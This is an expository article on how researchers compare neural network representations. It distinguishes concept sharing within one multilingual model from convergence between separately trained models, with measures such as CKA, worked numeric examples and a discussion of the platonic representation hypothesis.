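# Concept sharing inside one AI model and convergence between separately trained models

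## Two different claims about shared representations

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long intermediate lists of numbers. These lists are the network's representations of the input, and researchers compare them to find out whether networks encode the same things in the same way. They have found similarities both within single networks and between separate ones. A single network trained on many languages tends to give a sentence and its translation similar representations, and a network trained on images and text often does the same for a picture and its caption. Separately trained networks, which share no parts, also tend to arrange the same inputs in similar patterns, sometimes even when one has processed only text and the other only images.

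Agreement inside one network may arise because using its single set of weights for every language is the most efficient way for it to learn. Two networks trained separately have no common weights to reuse, so agreement inside one network is not by itself a good reason to expect agreement between networks.

### From a word to a vector

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. When a model trained on both English and French receives the word "dog" as a token, an entry in its fixed vocabulary, it looks up a starting list of numbers for that token. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to combine the numbers it receives into a new list. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole network as a chain of functions, one per layer. The representation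 of an input at a given layer is that layer's output.

Such a list, often thousands of numbers long, is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Within one model, inputs with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and farther from the one for "molasses".

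The French word "chien" is a different token with a different starting vector, but it passes through the same layers, with the same weights. After some layers, the vectors for "dog" and "chien" may be close together. They are unlikely to be identical, because the vector for "chien" must also encode that the text is French so that the model can continue in French. Properties like these that a network encodes in its activations are called features. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space, so one direction might represent "animal" and another "French".

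### One function on two inputs, or two functions

Within-model sharing is the claim that one network gives similar representations to inputs that mean the same but differ in language or modality (a kind of data, such as text or images). In symbols:

f(x) ≈ f(x′)

Here f is the network up to some layer, x is "dog" and x′ is "chien". The same function produces f(x) and f(x′), so they share a coordinate system. The seventeenth number in each vector is the activation of the same neuron, and the same later weights act on both vectors. So it makes sense to measure the distance between them directly.

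Cross-model convergence involves two functions, f and g, which might be an English-only model and a French-only model. The seventeenth number in f("dog") does not correspond to the seventeenth in g("chien"). Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that a model's internal coordinates are arbitrary, because applying any invertible change of coordinates at one layer and building its inverse into the layers that follow leaves the network's function unchanged.

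This also happens in practice, even in two dimensions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, which reduces each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. When the same autoencoder is trained several times from scratch, the digits end up in different positions each time, but the angles between them stay approximately the same. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) reports the same regularity across several kinds of network and data, as long as the data and modelling choices stay fixed between runs.

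Cross-model convergence is therefore a claim about pairs of inputs. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the counterparts of x₁, x₂ and so on: the same inputs again, or their translations, or the pictures that go with the captions. The claim is that, for every pair i and j,

⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ ≈ c · ⟨g(yᵢ), g(yⱼ)⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) and c is one positive constant for all pairs. If f places "dog" near "cat" and far from "bus", then g should place "chien" near "chat" and far from "autobus". Where the two sides match exactly and the spaces have equal dimension, some rotation or reflection, together with a uniform change of scale, carries all of f's vectors onto g's. Nothing in the claim requires f("dog") and g("chien") to point the same way.

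Neither claim implies the other. A multilingual network could represent "dog" and "chien" together to save capacity, even if an English-only and a French-only network would have organised their vocabularies quite differently. Languages could also share so much structure that separately trained networks always converge, but a network trained on both English and French might still store them in separate regions of its representation space, with the same shape in each.

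In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed that last possibility in small networks trained on pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but different words. They distinguish geometric similarity, which concerns distances and neighbourhoods, from coordinate alignment, which requires the network to encode the same information along the same directions. When the training data contained no mixed-language sentences, a single network developed geometric similarity but not coordinate alignment. A linear readout that recovered a hidden grammatical symbol from one language did poorly on the other, and more data of the same kind did not help much. So matching geometry inside one multilingual model does not by itself show that f(x) ≈ f(x′).

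### How to measure each kind of agreement

The plainest measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Because it takes a common coordinate system for granted, it can test within-model sharing, and on raw activations it cannot test cross-model convergence. Even inside one model a bare cosine is hard to interpret in a space of thousands of dimensions, so researchers usually ask whether a sentence lies closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the same foreign language.

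Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets round the coordinate problem. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, instead of comparing the vectors themselves. Put one model's vectors in a matrix X, one row per input, and the other's in a matrix Y, and shift each column so that its mean is zero. Then, in the simplest (linear) version:

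CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

with ‖ ‖ now meaning the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a helpful reading of it: each model yields a table of inner products between inputs, its kernel, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It is still a cosine, but one between two patterns of similarity.

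A small invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose an English-only model f and a French-only model g each represent four words, using two numbers per word.

| Word pair | English model f | French model g | Cosine between f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog / chien | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| cat / chat | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| car / voiture | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) | 0 |
| bus / autobus | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 0 |

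g is f rotated by 90 degrees, so each word's vector is perpendicular to its translation's, and their cosine similarity is 0. The similarities within each model are the same, though. The cosine between "dog" and "cat" in the English model is 0.8, as is the cosine between "chien" and "chat" in the French one, and all the other pairs match too. In the formula, ‖YᵀX‖² is 328, and ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are each the square root of 328, so CKA is exactly 1.

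If we swap the French vectors for "chat" and "voiture", the French model groups dogs with cars. The four cosines between f and g are still all 0, so cosine similarity cannot distinguish a French model that agrees with the English one from one that does not. CKA detects the difference, dropping to 72/328, or about 0.22.

CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled, but generally changes when one axis is stretched more than another. Kornblith and colleagues had two reasons for this design. First, networks are usually trained by gradient descent from random weights that typically favour no direction, so training is as likely to produce a rotated version of a network as the original. The same is not true of a stretched version. Second, a score that ignored every invertible linear map could not distinguish one full-rank representation from another once a layer had at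 least as many neurons as there were test inputs.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a more local measure. For each input, find its k nearest neighbours in one model and its k nearest in the other, and take the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap for input i = |S_f(i) ∩ S_g(i)| / k

The score is the average over all inputs. In the four-word example with k = 1, it is 1 before the swap and 0 after. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, preferred this score to CKA, with which they had found only a weak trend. They argued that CKA also counts how two models relate unconnected things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that those relations may not matter much. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the test set. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, as they used for images and captions, two unrelated representations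 would score about 0.01.

CKA and neighbour overlap can both test for convergence between models. Researchers also use them within one model to compare its English and French representations, but there they measure only the shape the two sets share.

A Procrustes rotation maps one model's coordinate system onto the other's. It is the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖, and a standard matrix decomposition gives it directly. After applying it, one can compare vectors from the two models using cosine similarity. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found a pattern similar to the four-word example in real monolingual models, each trained on text in a single language. The average CKA across 36 language pairs was 0.713, but searching one model for the vector nearest to a sentence's vector from the other found the correct translation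 only 0.2 per cent of the time. With one Procrustes rotation per language pair, the success rate rose to 88.7 per cent.

Each rotation was tested on sentences not used to fit it. This is essential because a rotation in 500 dimensions has about 125,000 adjustable numbers, enough to make a small set of unrelated vectors line up. Procrustes rotations are also a test of cross-model convergence. But if the English and French representations within one network match only after a substantial rotation, that counts against within-model sharing.

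All these scores are correlational. They show that two sets of vectors resemble each other, but not whether the network uses the resemblance. Activation patching can test this. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which one runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves some of its activations. One then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment isolates. For example, taking the saved activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum changes the language but keeps the landmark.

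Patching tests sharing within one model directly, by moving an activation from a French prompt into an English one and checking whether it still works. It can also test convergence between models, but the activation must first be mapped into the second model's representation space. When Zhou and colleagues moved activations from an English model into models of other languages, the answers usually shifted the right way if they had used a rotation to do this mapping. Without the rotation, the results were worse than chance.

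### The platonic representation hypothesis and the semantic hub hypothesis

Each of the two claims has a well-known hypothesis built on it. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that separate networks trained with different objectives, on different data and modalities, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world outside only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the events that give rise to both are the world.

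Huh and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the weaker "Anna Karenina scenario", an earlier label for the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world alike. Their hypothesis adds that what the networks agree on reflects the statistics of the world behind the data. They also predict that agreement will grow with scale because of broader tasks, larger capacity and deep networks' bias towards simple solutions. Two networks could agree without the stronger claim being true, for instance if both learned the same quirks of a common dataset.

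The hypothesis's four proposers acknowledge that their mathematical argument strictly holds only if each kind of data preserves all the information in the underlying events. A caption, for example, does not preserve everything in a picture. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised three of the proposers, considers this limit more serious than they do. He told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong, and that people visit art museums for something the catalogue cannot give them.

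The semantic hub hypothesis is about a single network. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model trained on several types of data learns one common space, in which inputs with similar meanings lie close together whatever their type. The alternative is a model that divides its space and processes each type in a separate part. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain integrates information from separate "spokes" for sight, hearing and so on. Their formal test is whether a text lies nearer to its translation than to an unrelated text in the other language.

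They also claim that if a model has one dominant training language, that language anchors the common space. For example, if a mostly English model is given the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", its middle layers should produce a vector closer to the English word "write" than to the Chinese word for it. They looked for such effects in several languages, arithmetic, code, images and audio.

Wu and colleagues call their work "complementary and distinct" from studies that find structural similarities between models trained, usually independently, on different types of data. They include Huh and colleagues' paper on the platonic hypothesis among those studies. The difference they give is that studies of separate models need an alignment map to get from one model's space to another's, while a jointly trained model processes its different inputs in one space.

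### Why the two are easy to run together

Other authors have separated the two claims less strictly. Huh and colleagues argue that models trained on different modalities converge, and much of their evidence concerns separately trained networks. For example, a single linear map can connect a vision model to a language model well enough to answer questions about pictures. But they also cite a 2023 OpenAI result that training a language model jointly with a vision model improved its performance on language tasks.

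That result compares the task scores, not the representations, of a jointly trained system and one trained on text alone. Images may have helped because they depict the same world that the text describes, which would fit the platonic hypothesis. But they may also have helped because the joint system had more data, or because weights it learned for one modality were useful for the other. Huh and colleagues cite the result again when they discuss the implications of their hypothesis. It fits better there, because if a common representation exists, data from either modality should help a model learn it. Confirming that prediction gives the hypothesis some support, but rather little, since the result has other plausible explanations.

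Doshi and colleagues similarly open by stating the hypothesis about different models, then offer as consistent with it the observation that multilingual models represent translated sentences alike. But that observation would also be consistent with separately trained models never converging, because joint training introduces a cause of similarity that separate training lacks. This cause is reuse pressure, meaning whatever in a network's capacity, objective or learning dynamics favours using the same weights for several kinds of input. A model that has already learned to tell animals from vehicles in English may reduce its errors on French fastest by processing "chien" with the same weights. The vectors for "dog" and "chien" would then become more similar, regardless of how a French-only model might have represented "chien".

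Zhou and colleagues suspect that the sharing in multilingual models comes partly from joint training and partly from a convergence that would have happened without it, and they consider the second part substantial. Their evidence for this convergence comes from monolingual models. A similarity score from a finished multilingual model reflects both causes together and can't show how much each contributes.

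## What theory says about sharing and about convergence

Theories of learning offer several reasons why one network might use the same weights for two languages, and mostly different reasons why separately trained networks might become similar. The two sets of reasons sometimes conflict. For example, a shortage of capacity encourages one network to share weights, whereas Huh and colleagues expect separate networks to converge when capacity is plentiful.

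### Hinton's two families

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew two family trees of identical shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. Roberto and Maria occupy the same places in the Italian tree as Christopher and Penelope in the English one. A network had to learn facts such as "Christopher has-wife Penelope" by producing the second person when given the first person and the relationship.

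Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that Christopher was more like Roberto than like anyone else. The input units for both families fed into the same group of hidden units (units between input and output). During training, the network had to learn a pattern of activity across that group for each of the 24 people.

Hinton argued that a network with too few units to store every fact separately benefits from representing the two families alike. Suppose one hidden unit is active for old people and another for relationships between people of the same age, such as has-husband in these families. A later unit can combine the two and narrow the answer to old people. Hinton called this step a micro-inference. Because it helps with many facts, it makes better use of a unit than storing a single fact would. If both families use the same "old" unit, the micro-inference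 works for both.

Training may not find that solution. Hinton reported that the network's patterns made explicit the features that were only implicit in the facts, but Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, reran the network with less success. Each tree yields 52 facts, and Melz trained the network on all the English facts and all but four of the Italian ones. Melz used a faster version of back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the difference between its actual and desired outputs (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*).

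The network learned every fact in its training set but got all four facts left out of it wrong. Its hidden patterns loosely separated the English people from the Italians but showed little correspondence between the two trees. Melz then forced corresponding people to have equal weights to every hidden unit except one, which marked nationality. This time the network got all four missing facts right. Four facts are a small test, but they show that a network can fail to learn a useful shared solution even when one is available.

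### Why weight decay favours sharing

Melz also tried weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and found that it could somewhat improve transfer between the families. A small invented example shows why it might. Suppose that an output unit for "animal" should have the value 1 when the input is either "dog" or "chien". Each word reaches the output through a hidden unit, and the two weights on its path must multiply to 1.

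If each word has its own hidden unit, the cheapest choice is to set all four weights to 1, and their squares add up to 4. If the words share a hidden unit, they also share its output weight b, and each needs an input weight of 1/b. The sum of squares is then

b² + 2/b²

which has a minimum of 2√2, or about 2.83. With n languages the separate solution costs 2n and the shared one 2√n, so the advantage of sharing grows with the number of languages. It depends, however, on the words calling for the same output. The French continuation of a French sentence is a different string of tokens from the English one, so a language model can share only part of the path.

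### The neural race

Sharing can also emerge without any penalty or shortage of units, because shared weights learn faster. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) derived this in *The Neural Race Reduction* for gated deep linear networks. Each layer in these networks only multiplies its input by a matrix, but gates switch some connections on or off for each input. The gates let the network compute functions that a purely linear one cannot, while keeping the mathematics of learning tractable.

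Call a complete path from an input to an output a route. The weights W on a connection e then change during training according to

τ dW/dt = Σ (W_after)ᵀ E (W_before)ᵀ

where the sum runs over all the routes that use connection e, and τ sets the time scale. For each route, E is the part of the relation between inputs and targets that the network has not yet learned, and W_before and W_after are the products of the weights before and after e. A connection on many routes receives many contributions. If they agree, it learns quickly. If English and French called for opposite changes to the same weight, their contributions would cancel. Saxe and colleagues assumed that all routes have the same mapping to learn, which guarantees agreement.

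They applied the equation to a network with M kinds of input and M kinds of output, which must learn the same mapping for all M² combinations. It could give each combination its own pathway through the middle of the network, or send all of them through one. Let P be the number of combinations that use a given middle pathway. For each pattern in the data, learning then reduces to two equations:

τ dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) B₂B₁ (S − B₂B₁²D)

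τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) B₁² (S − B₂B₁²D)

B₁ is the strength of the pattern in the first and last layers, and B₂ is its strength in the middle layer. S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to targets, and D measures how much the inputs vary along it.

Learning stops when the bracket reaches zero, at B₂B₁² = S/D. P does not appear in that condition and affects only the speed of learning, so a network with a dedicated pathway for every combination also learns its training data perfectly. With ten kinds of input and output, going from fully separate pathways (P = 1) to a fully shared one (P = 100) raises the coefficient in the first equation from 0.01 to 0.1 and the coefficient in the second from 0.01 to 1. When both kinds of pathway exist in one network, the shared one removes most of the error before the separate ones have learned much, so little error remains for them to learn from.

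For the shared pathway to dominate, the initial weights must be small, because large random weights already provide enough distinct features to solve the task. In simulations with large initial weights, the network learned its training combinations but kept a different representation for each kind of input, and failed on combinations outside its training set. Training must also link enough inputs to enough outputs. Saxe and colleagues found that sharing dominated reliably once they trained the network on about 40 per cent of the combinations. They found a similar threshold with real images, where the kinds of input were up to 100 transformed versions of a set of handwritten digits.

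This second condition matters for multilingual models. If every document in a ten-language corpus is in only one language, the corpus links each language only to itself, which is 10 per cent of the possible combinations. The comparison is rough because real corpora include translations and mixed-language text, and because Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand, whereas a language model must learn its own. But it is consistent with what Doshi and colleagues found: small networks trained without mixed-language sentences did not encode two artificial languages along the same directions.

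Between separately trained networks there is no such race, because no weight lies on a route in both.

### Three proposed causes of convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why separately trained networks might converge. The first is that a representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy more constraints than one that works for a few. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can place "dog" and "cat" anywhere on the animal side. If it must also predict which one barks, which one people keep in flats and which one chases the other, fewer arrangements will work. Predicting the next token of varied text amounts to a very large number of such tasks.

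Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had earlier named this idea the contravariance principle, in work on how to explain the brain with models. As Huh and colleagues summarise it, hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones. Two systems that succeed at a harder task therefore have less room to differ.

Their second proposed cause is capacity. If one representation is best for a task, small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations instead. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the common optimum. This assumes that a single optimum exists and that training can find it. Hinton's argument from economy predicts the opposite effect of size, because a larger network has less need to use one unit for two languages. But the neural race does not depend on scarcity, so large networks may still share. Experiments that vary the size of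 a joint model can help separate these possibilities.

The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to learn simple fits, and that this tendency strengthens as networks grow. It comes partly from explicit penalties such as weight decay and partly from the training process itself.

Even if fewer networks can solve a set of tasks, those networks can still have different internal geometry. Stretching one layer's representation doesn't change a network's outputs if the next layer undoes the stretch, so no additional task can rule out the stretched version of a successful network. The first two causes therefore cannot produce similar geometry unless something else, such as a simplicity bias, also selects among networks that compute the same function.

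### Convergence in an idealised world

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which the geometry does come out the same. They consider contrastive learners, networks that learn to distinguish things that occur close together from things paired at random. Given enough data and successful training, such a network's representation f satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

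where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. It is positive for things that occur together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose that every event in the world has exactly one image and one description, and that no two events share either. Any two images then occur together with the same probability as their descriptions. A learner trained on images and one trained on descriptions therefore arrive at the same table of inner products, apart from the constant, even though they share no weights or data.

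The same reasoning would apply to English and French if one were an exact relabelling of the other and both corpora described events with the same frequencies. Real languages and corpora don't meet either condition exactly, so the argument shows how convergence could arise, but not how close real models should come. As a partial check, Huh and colleagues compared which colours occur together in photographs with which occur together in text. Both sources gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled human judgements of colour similarity.

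### How much the outputs determine

Identifiability theory starts from the outputs. If two models make exactly the same predictions, how different can their representations be? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answered this for models whose predictions have the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the final representation of the input x, and g(y) is a vector for the possible output y. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. The family includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's earlier language models, and many image classifiers.

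The proof takes two possible outputs, a and b. If the models f and f′ assign them the same probabilities, the ratios of those probabilities also match. Taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x)

If the representation has m dimensions, m such pairs give m linear equations. Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition requires the differences between output vectors to point in enough independent directions. When it holds, solving the equations gives f′(x) = A f(x), where A is the same invertible matrix for every input. Language models can easily meet the condition because they have far more tokens than dimensions.

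The matrix A need not be a rotation, so it can change the angles between vectors. In the earlier four-word English model, "dog" is at (2, 1), "cat" at (1, 2) and "car" at (−1, −2). If we shrink the plane to a third of its size along the diagonal through (1, 1) and stretch it threefold along the other diagonal, "dog" moves to (2, −1), "cat" to (−1, 2) and "car" to (1, −2). The cosine between "dog" and "cat" falls from 0.8 to −0.8, while the cosine between "dog" and "car" rises from −0.8 to 0.8. If the output vectors change to compensate, every prediction stays the same. Two models with identical outputs can therefore differ in whether "dog" has a higher cosine similarity to "cat" or to "car".

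Real models never have exactly equal outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee even a linear relation between representations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They started with a model that puts each class of inputs in a cluster near that class's output vector, then made a second model by rearranging the clusters and their output vectors together. As the output vectors get longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same correct answers, so the divergence approaches zero, but the clusters remain in different places.

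In a simulation of this, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a correlation score that equals 1 for linearly related representations stayed at about 0.001. This happens because the KL divergence gives little weight to improbable answers. Two models may both assign nearly all the probability to "cat" for a picture while ranking "spaceship" and "chair" differently, and those rankings also depend on the geometry of the representations.

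Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The two runs had almost equal test losses, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Such rearrangements are probably more common in this classifier than in a large model, because its final representation had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten clusters.

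They also found a stricter measure of the distance between models, and a small enough distance by this measure does guarantee similar representations. It compares the models' log-probabilities across nearly all possible outputs, including unlikely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, which can be at most 1, is at most 2mε, where m is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005, and the CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply. On a simple artificial task, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations, which gives some support to Huh and colleagues' capacity argument.

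Both theorems concern only the final representations and output vectors, and they compare models with the same inputs and the same possible outputs. An English-only model and a French-only model have different inputs and outputs, so the theorems would apply to them only on the assumption that French behaves like relabelled English. Much of the disagreement about convergence is over how close that assumption is to being true.

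### A proof of perfect convergence

A stronger result selects one geometry from all those that produce the same outputs. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, considered networks of the form

output = M₂ W_D … W₁ M₁ x

in which training adjusts the matrices W₁ to W_D, while M₁ and M₂ are fixed, invertible matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in width, depth and fixed matrices. They may also see the data in different forms, as long as an invertible matrix converts one form into the other. Both learn to predict the same targets, which are a linear function of the data plus random noise.

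The proof relies on a side effect of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps based on random batches of data. To a first approximation, these steps minimise the ordinary error plus a small penalty on the average squared size of the gradient. The penalty distinguishes between networks with identical outputs. Multiply one layer's weights by s and divide the next layer's by s, and the outputs do not change. But the first layer's gradients shrink by a factor of s and the second's grow by the same factor. If their average squared sizes were originally a and b, their contribution to the penalty becomes

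a/s² + b s²

This has a single minimum, where s⁴ = a/b. The same reasoning fixes the stretch along every direction in the representation, leaving only rotations free. At the minimum, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a uniform change of scale.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) presented the original theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics* and tested it by training two six-layer networks on differently transformed images of handwritten digits. The networks became aligned at every pair of layers. The mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues propose. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so they do not differ in capacity or in the simplicity of that function.

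The theorem's conditions make it a poor guide to how closely English-only and French-only models should agree. The theorem allows the two networks to receive different forms of the input but requires them to have the same targets. Ziyin and Chuang show that transforming the targets generally breaks the perfect match, and a French model predicts different tokens from an English one. Information that only one of the networks receives can also break the match. In the theorem's networks, every layer matches every other partly because the middle layers only rotate their input and do little useful computation, unlike the layers of a practical language model.

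Weight decay also prevents a perfect match in this setting. It balances the sizes of the weights across layers, whereas the gradient penalty balances the gradients, and the resulting representation depends on the form in which each network received the data. A penalty that encourages concept sharing within one network can therefore prevent two networks from matching perfectly. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, list weight decay as a possible source of the simplicity bias that they expect to make networks converge. Both can be right if weight decay prevents a perfect match but promotes an approximate one, which the theorem does not address.

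Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a theory of approximate agreement between models. They treat the representation of an input as a sum of directions, one for each of the input's few attributes, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every model, but each model has its own directions and weights for them. Two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any good model, but the exact distance will vary between models. This would explain why models often agree on nearest neighbours but agree less on overall geometry. The theory assumes that separately trained models pick out the same attributes, so it does not explain why they would.

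### Two constructed cases

Small models of the four words from before make it concrete that neither claim implies the other. P and Q are two multilingual models that were trained separately, and each gives a word and its translation the same vector. H is a single model trained on both languages that uses four numbers per word. (A real model would also have to mark which language a word belongs to, which the table leaves out.)

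| Word pair | P, both languages | Q, both languages | H, English word | H, French word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog / chien | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 2) |
| cat / chat | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2, 1) |
| car / voiture | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, −1) |
| bus / autobus | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2) |

In both P and Q, the cosine between each word and its translation is 1, so each model shares perfectly between languages. But "dog" is nearest to "cat" in P and to "car" in Q. The CKA between the two models is 72/328, or about 0.22, and they have no nearest neighbours in common. Q's vectors are P's after the stretch described above, so a later layer in Q can undo it and produce the same outputs as P. Two models can therefore share completely between languages and perform equally well, yet agree poorly with each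 other.

The English-only and French-only models from the earlier example illustrate the opposite case. Their CKA is exactly 1, the maximum, yet a joint model that contains both need not share concepts between the languages. Suppose H contains a copy of each, with English in its first two coordinates and French in its last two. The cosine between any English word and any French word in H is then 0, even for translations. If the joint model's later layers also keep the languages apart, it can perform as well as the two monolingual models. Saxe and colleagues showed that this separate-pathway solution can reach zero training error.

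These cases show only what is logically possible. H uses twice as many dimensions as it needs, so limited capacity, weight decay and the neural race all make it a less likely result of training. In the idealised networks of Ziyin and Chuang, the gradient penalty would rule out at least one of P and Q. But the pressures against H act within one network, and the penalty against P or Q also applies to networks trained on a single kind of data. Evidence that training avoids H is therefore not evidence that it avoids producing P and Q, or vice versa.

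### Many tasks as a common cause

One theoretical argument links the two claims. Huh and colleagues propose that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Joint training adds tasks, so training on both English and French could lead a network to share concepts between the languages and also make it more similar to other networks trained on both.

This second effect depends on the first, because training on another language can narrow the choice of a representation only if the network also uses that representation for that language. In H, the French tasks constrain only the last two coordinates, so adding French to its training leaves the English words as free to take different arrangements as before. But in a network that represents "dog" and "chien" together, a French task that depends on what dogs are like also constrains the vector for "dog".

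If this is right, two multilingual models that share concepts across languages should resemble each other more than two otherwise similar monolingual models do. The effect does not apply to an English-only and a French-only model, since neither has to solve the other's tasks. If those two converge, the constraints must come from the variety of tasks within each language or from a shared training bias.

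## When agreement counts as evidence

Joint training gives one network reasons to represent English and French alike that two separate networks would not have. A sceptic can use this to argue that concept sharing inside a multilingual model is poor evidence for convergence:

1. In a multilingual model, all the languages pass through the same weights.
2. Training favours using those weights for several languages at once.
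3. A multilingual model would therefore probably share concepts between languages whether or not separately trained networks converge.
4. So finding that it shares them tells us little about whether separately trained networks converge.

The first claim is true by design, except for the entries for individual tokens. The second is empirical. Theory supports it under some conditions, and experiments can test it by varying how much a network can share. The third is also empirical and is the easiest to challenge, because sharing and convergence might both require the same thing. The step from the third claim to the fourth is purely an inference, which probability theory can make exact.

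If the argument succeeds, concept sharing inside a multilingual model is only weak evidence that separately trained networks converge, but those networks could still converge perfectly.

### Likelihood ratios

Let C be the claim that separately trained networks generally converge, and let E be an observation. The strength of E as evidence for C is the likelihood ratio:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim C is true, divided by its probability if C is false. Multiplying the odds on C before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the ratio is 1, the observation is no evidence for or against C, however striking it is.

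The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not estimates from data. In each row, C starts with a probability of 0.50.

| Observation | Probability if C is true | Probability if C is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A multilingual model shares concepts | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| Separately trained models align | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| A multilingual model does not share concepts | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

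For the first row, the new probability is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 0.53. Alignment between separate models is slightly less likely than sharing if C is true, but it is much stronger evidence for C because it is much less likely if C is false. Its probability in that case is still 0.20 because a study might find alignment for other reasons, such as overlapping training data.

The last row follows from the first. If sharing is almost inevitable, finding a multilingual model that does not share concepts would be more informative than finding one that does. With these numbers, that finding would halve the probability of convergence.

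### A common cause

The best reply to the sceptic is that, although sharing does not cause convergence, both have a common cause. Suppose a network can benefit from reusing its weights for two languages only if the languages have matching structure, meaning that words and their translations stand in similar relations to other words. Separate English and French networks would also be unlikely to converge without matching structure. Sharing would then be evidence of matching structure, which makes convergence more likely.

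For a small invented case, let matching structure have a probability of 0.5. Convergence has a probability of 0.9 with it and 0.1 without it, which again gives 0.50 overall. Sharing has a probability of 0.9 with matching structure and s without it. Assume also that once we know whether the structures match, sharing tells us nothing more about convergence. Then:

P(matching structure | sharing) = 0.9 / (0.9 + s)

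P(C | sharing) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(matching structure | sharing)

| s, the probability of sharing without matching structure | Likelihood ratio | Probability of C after observing sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
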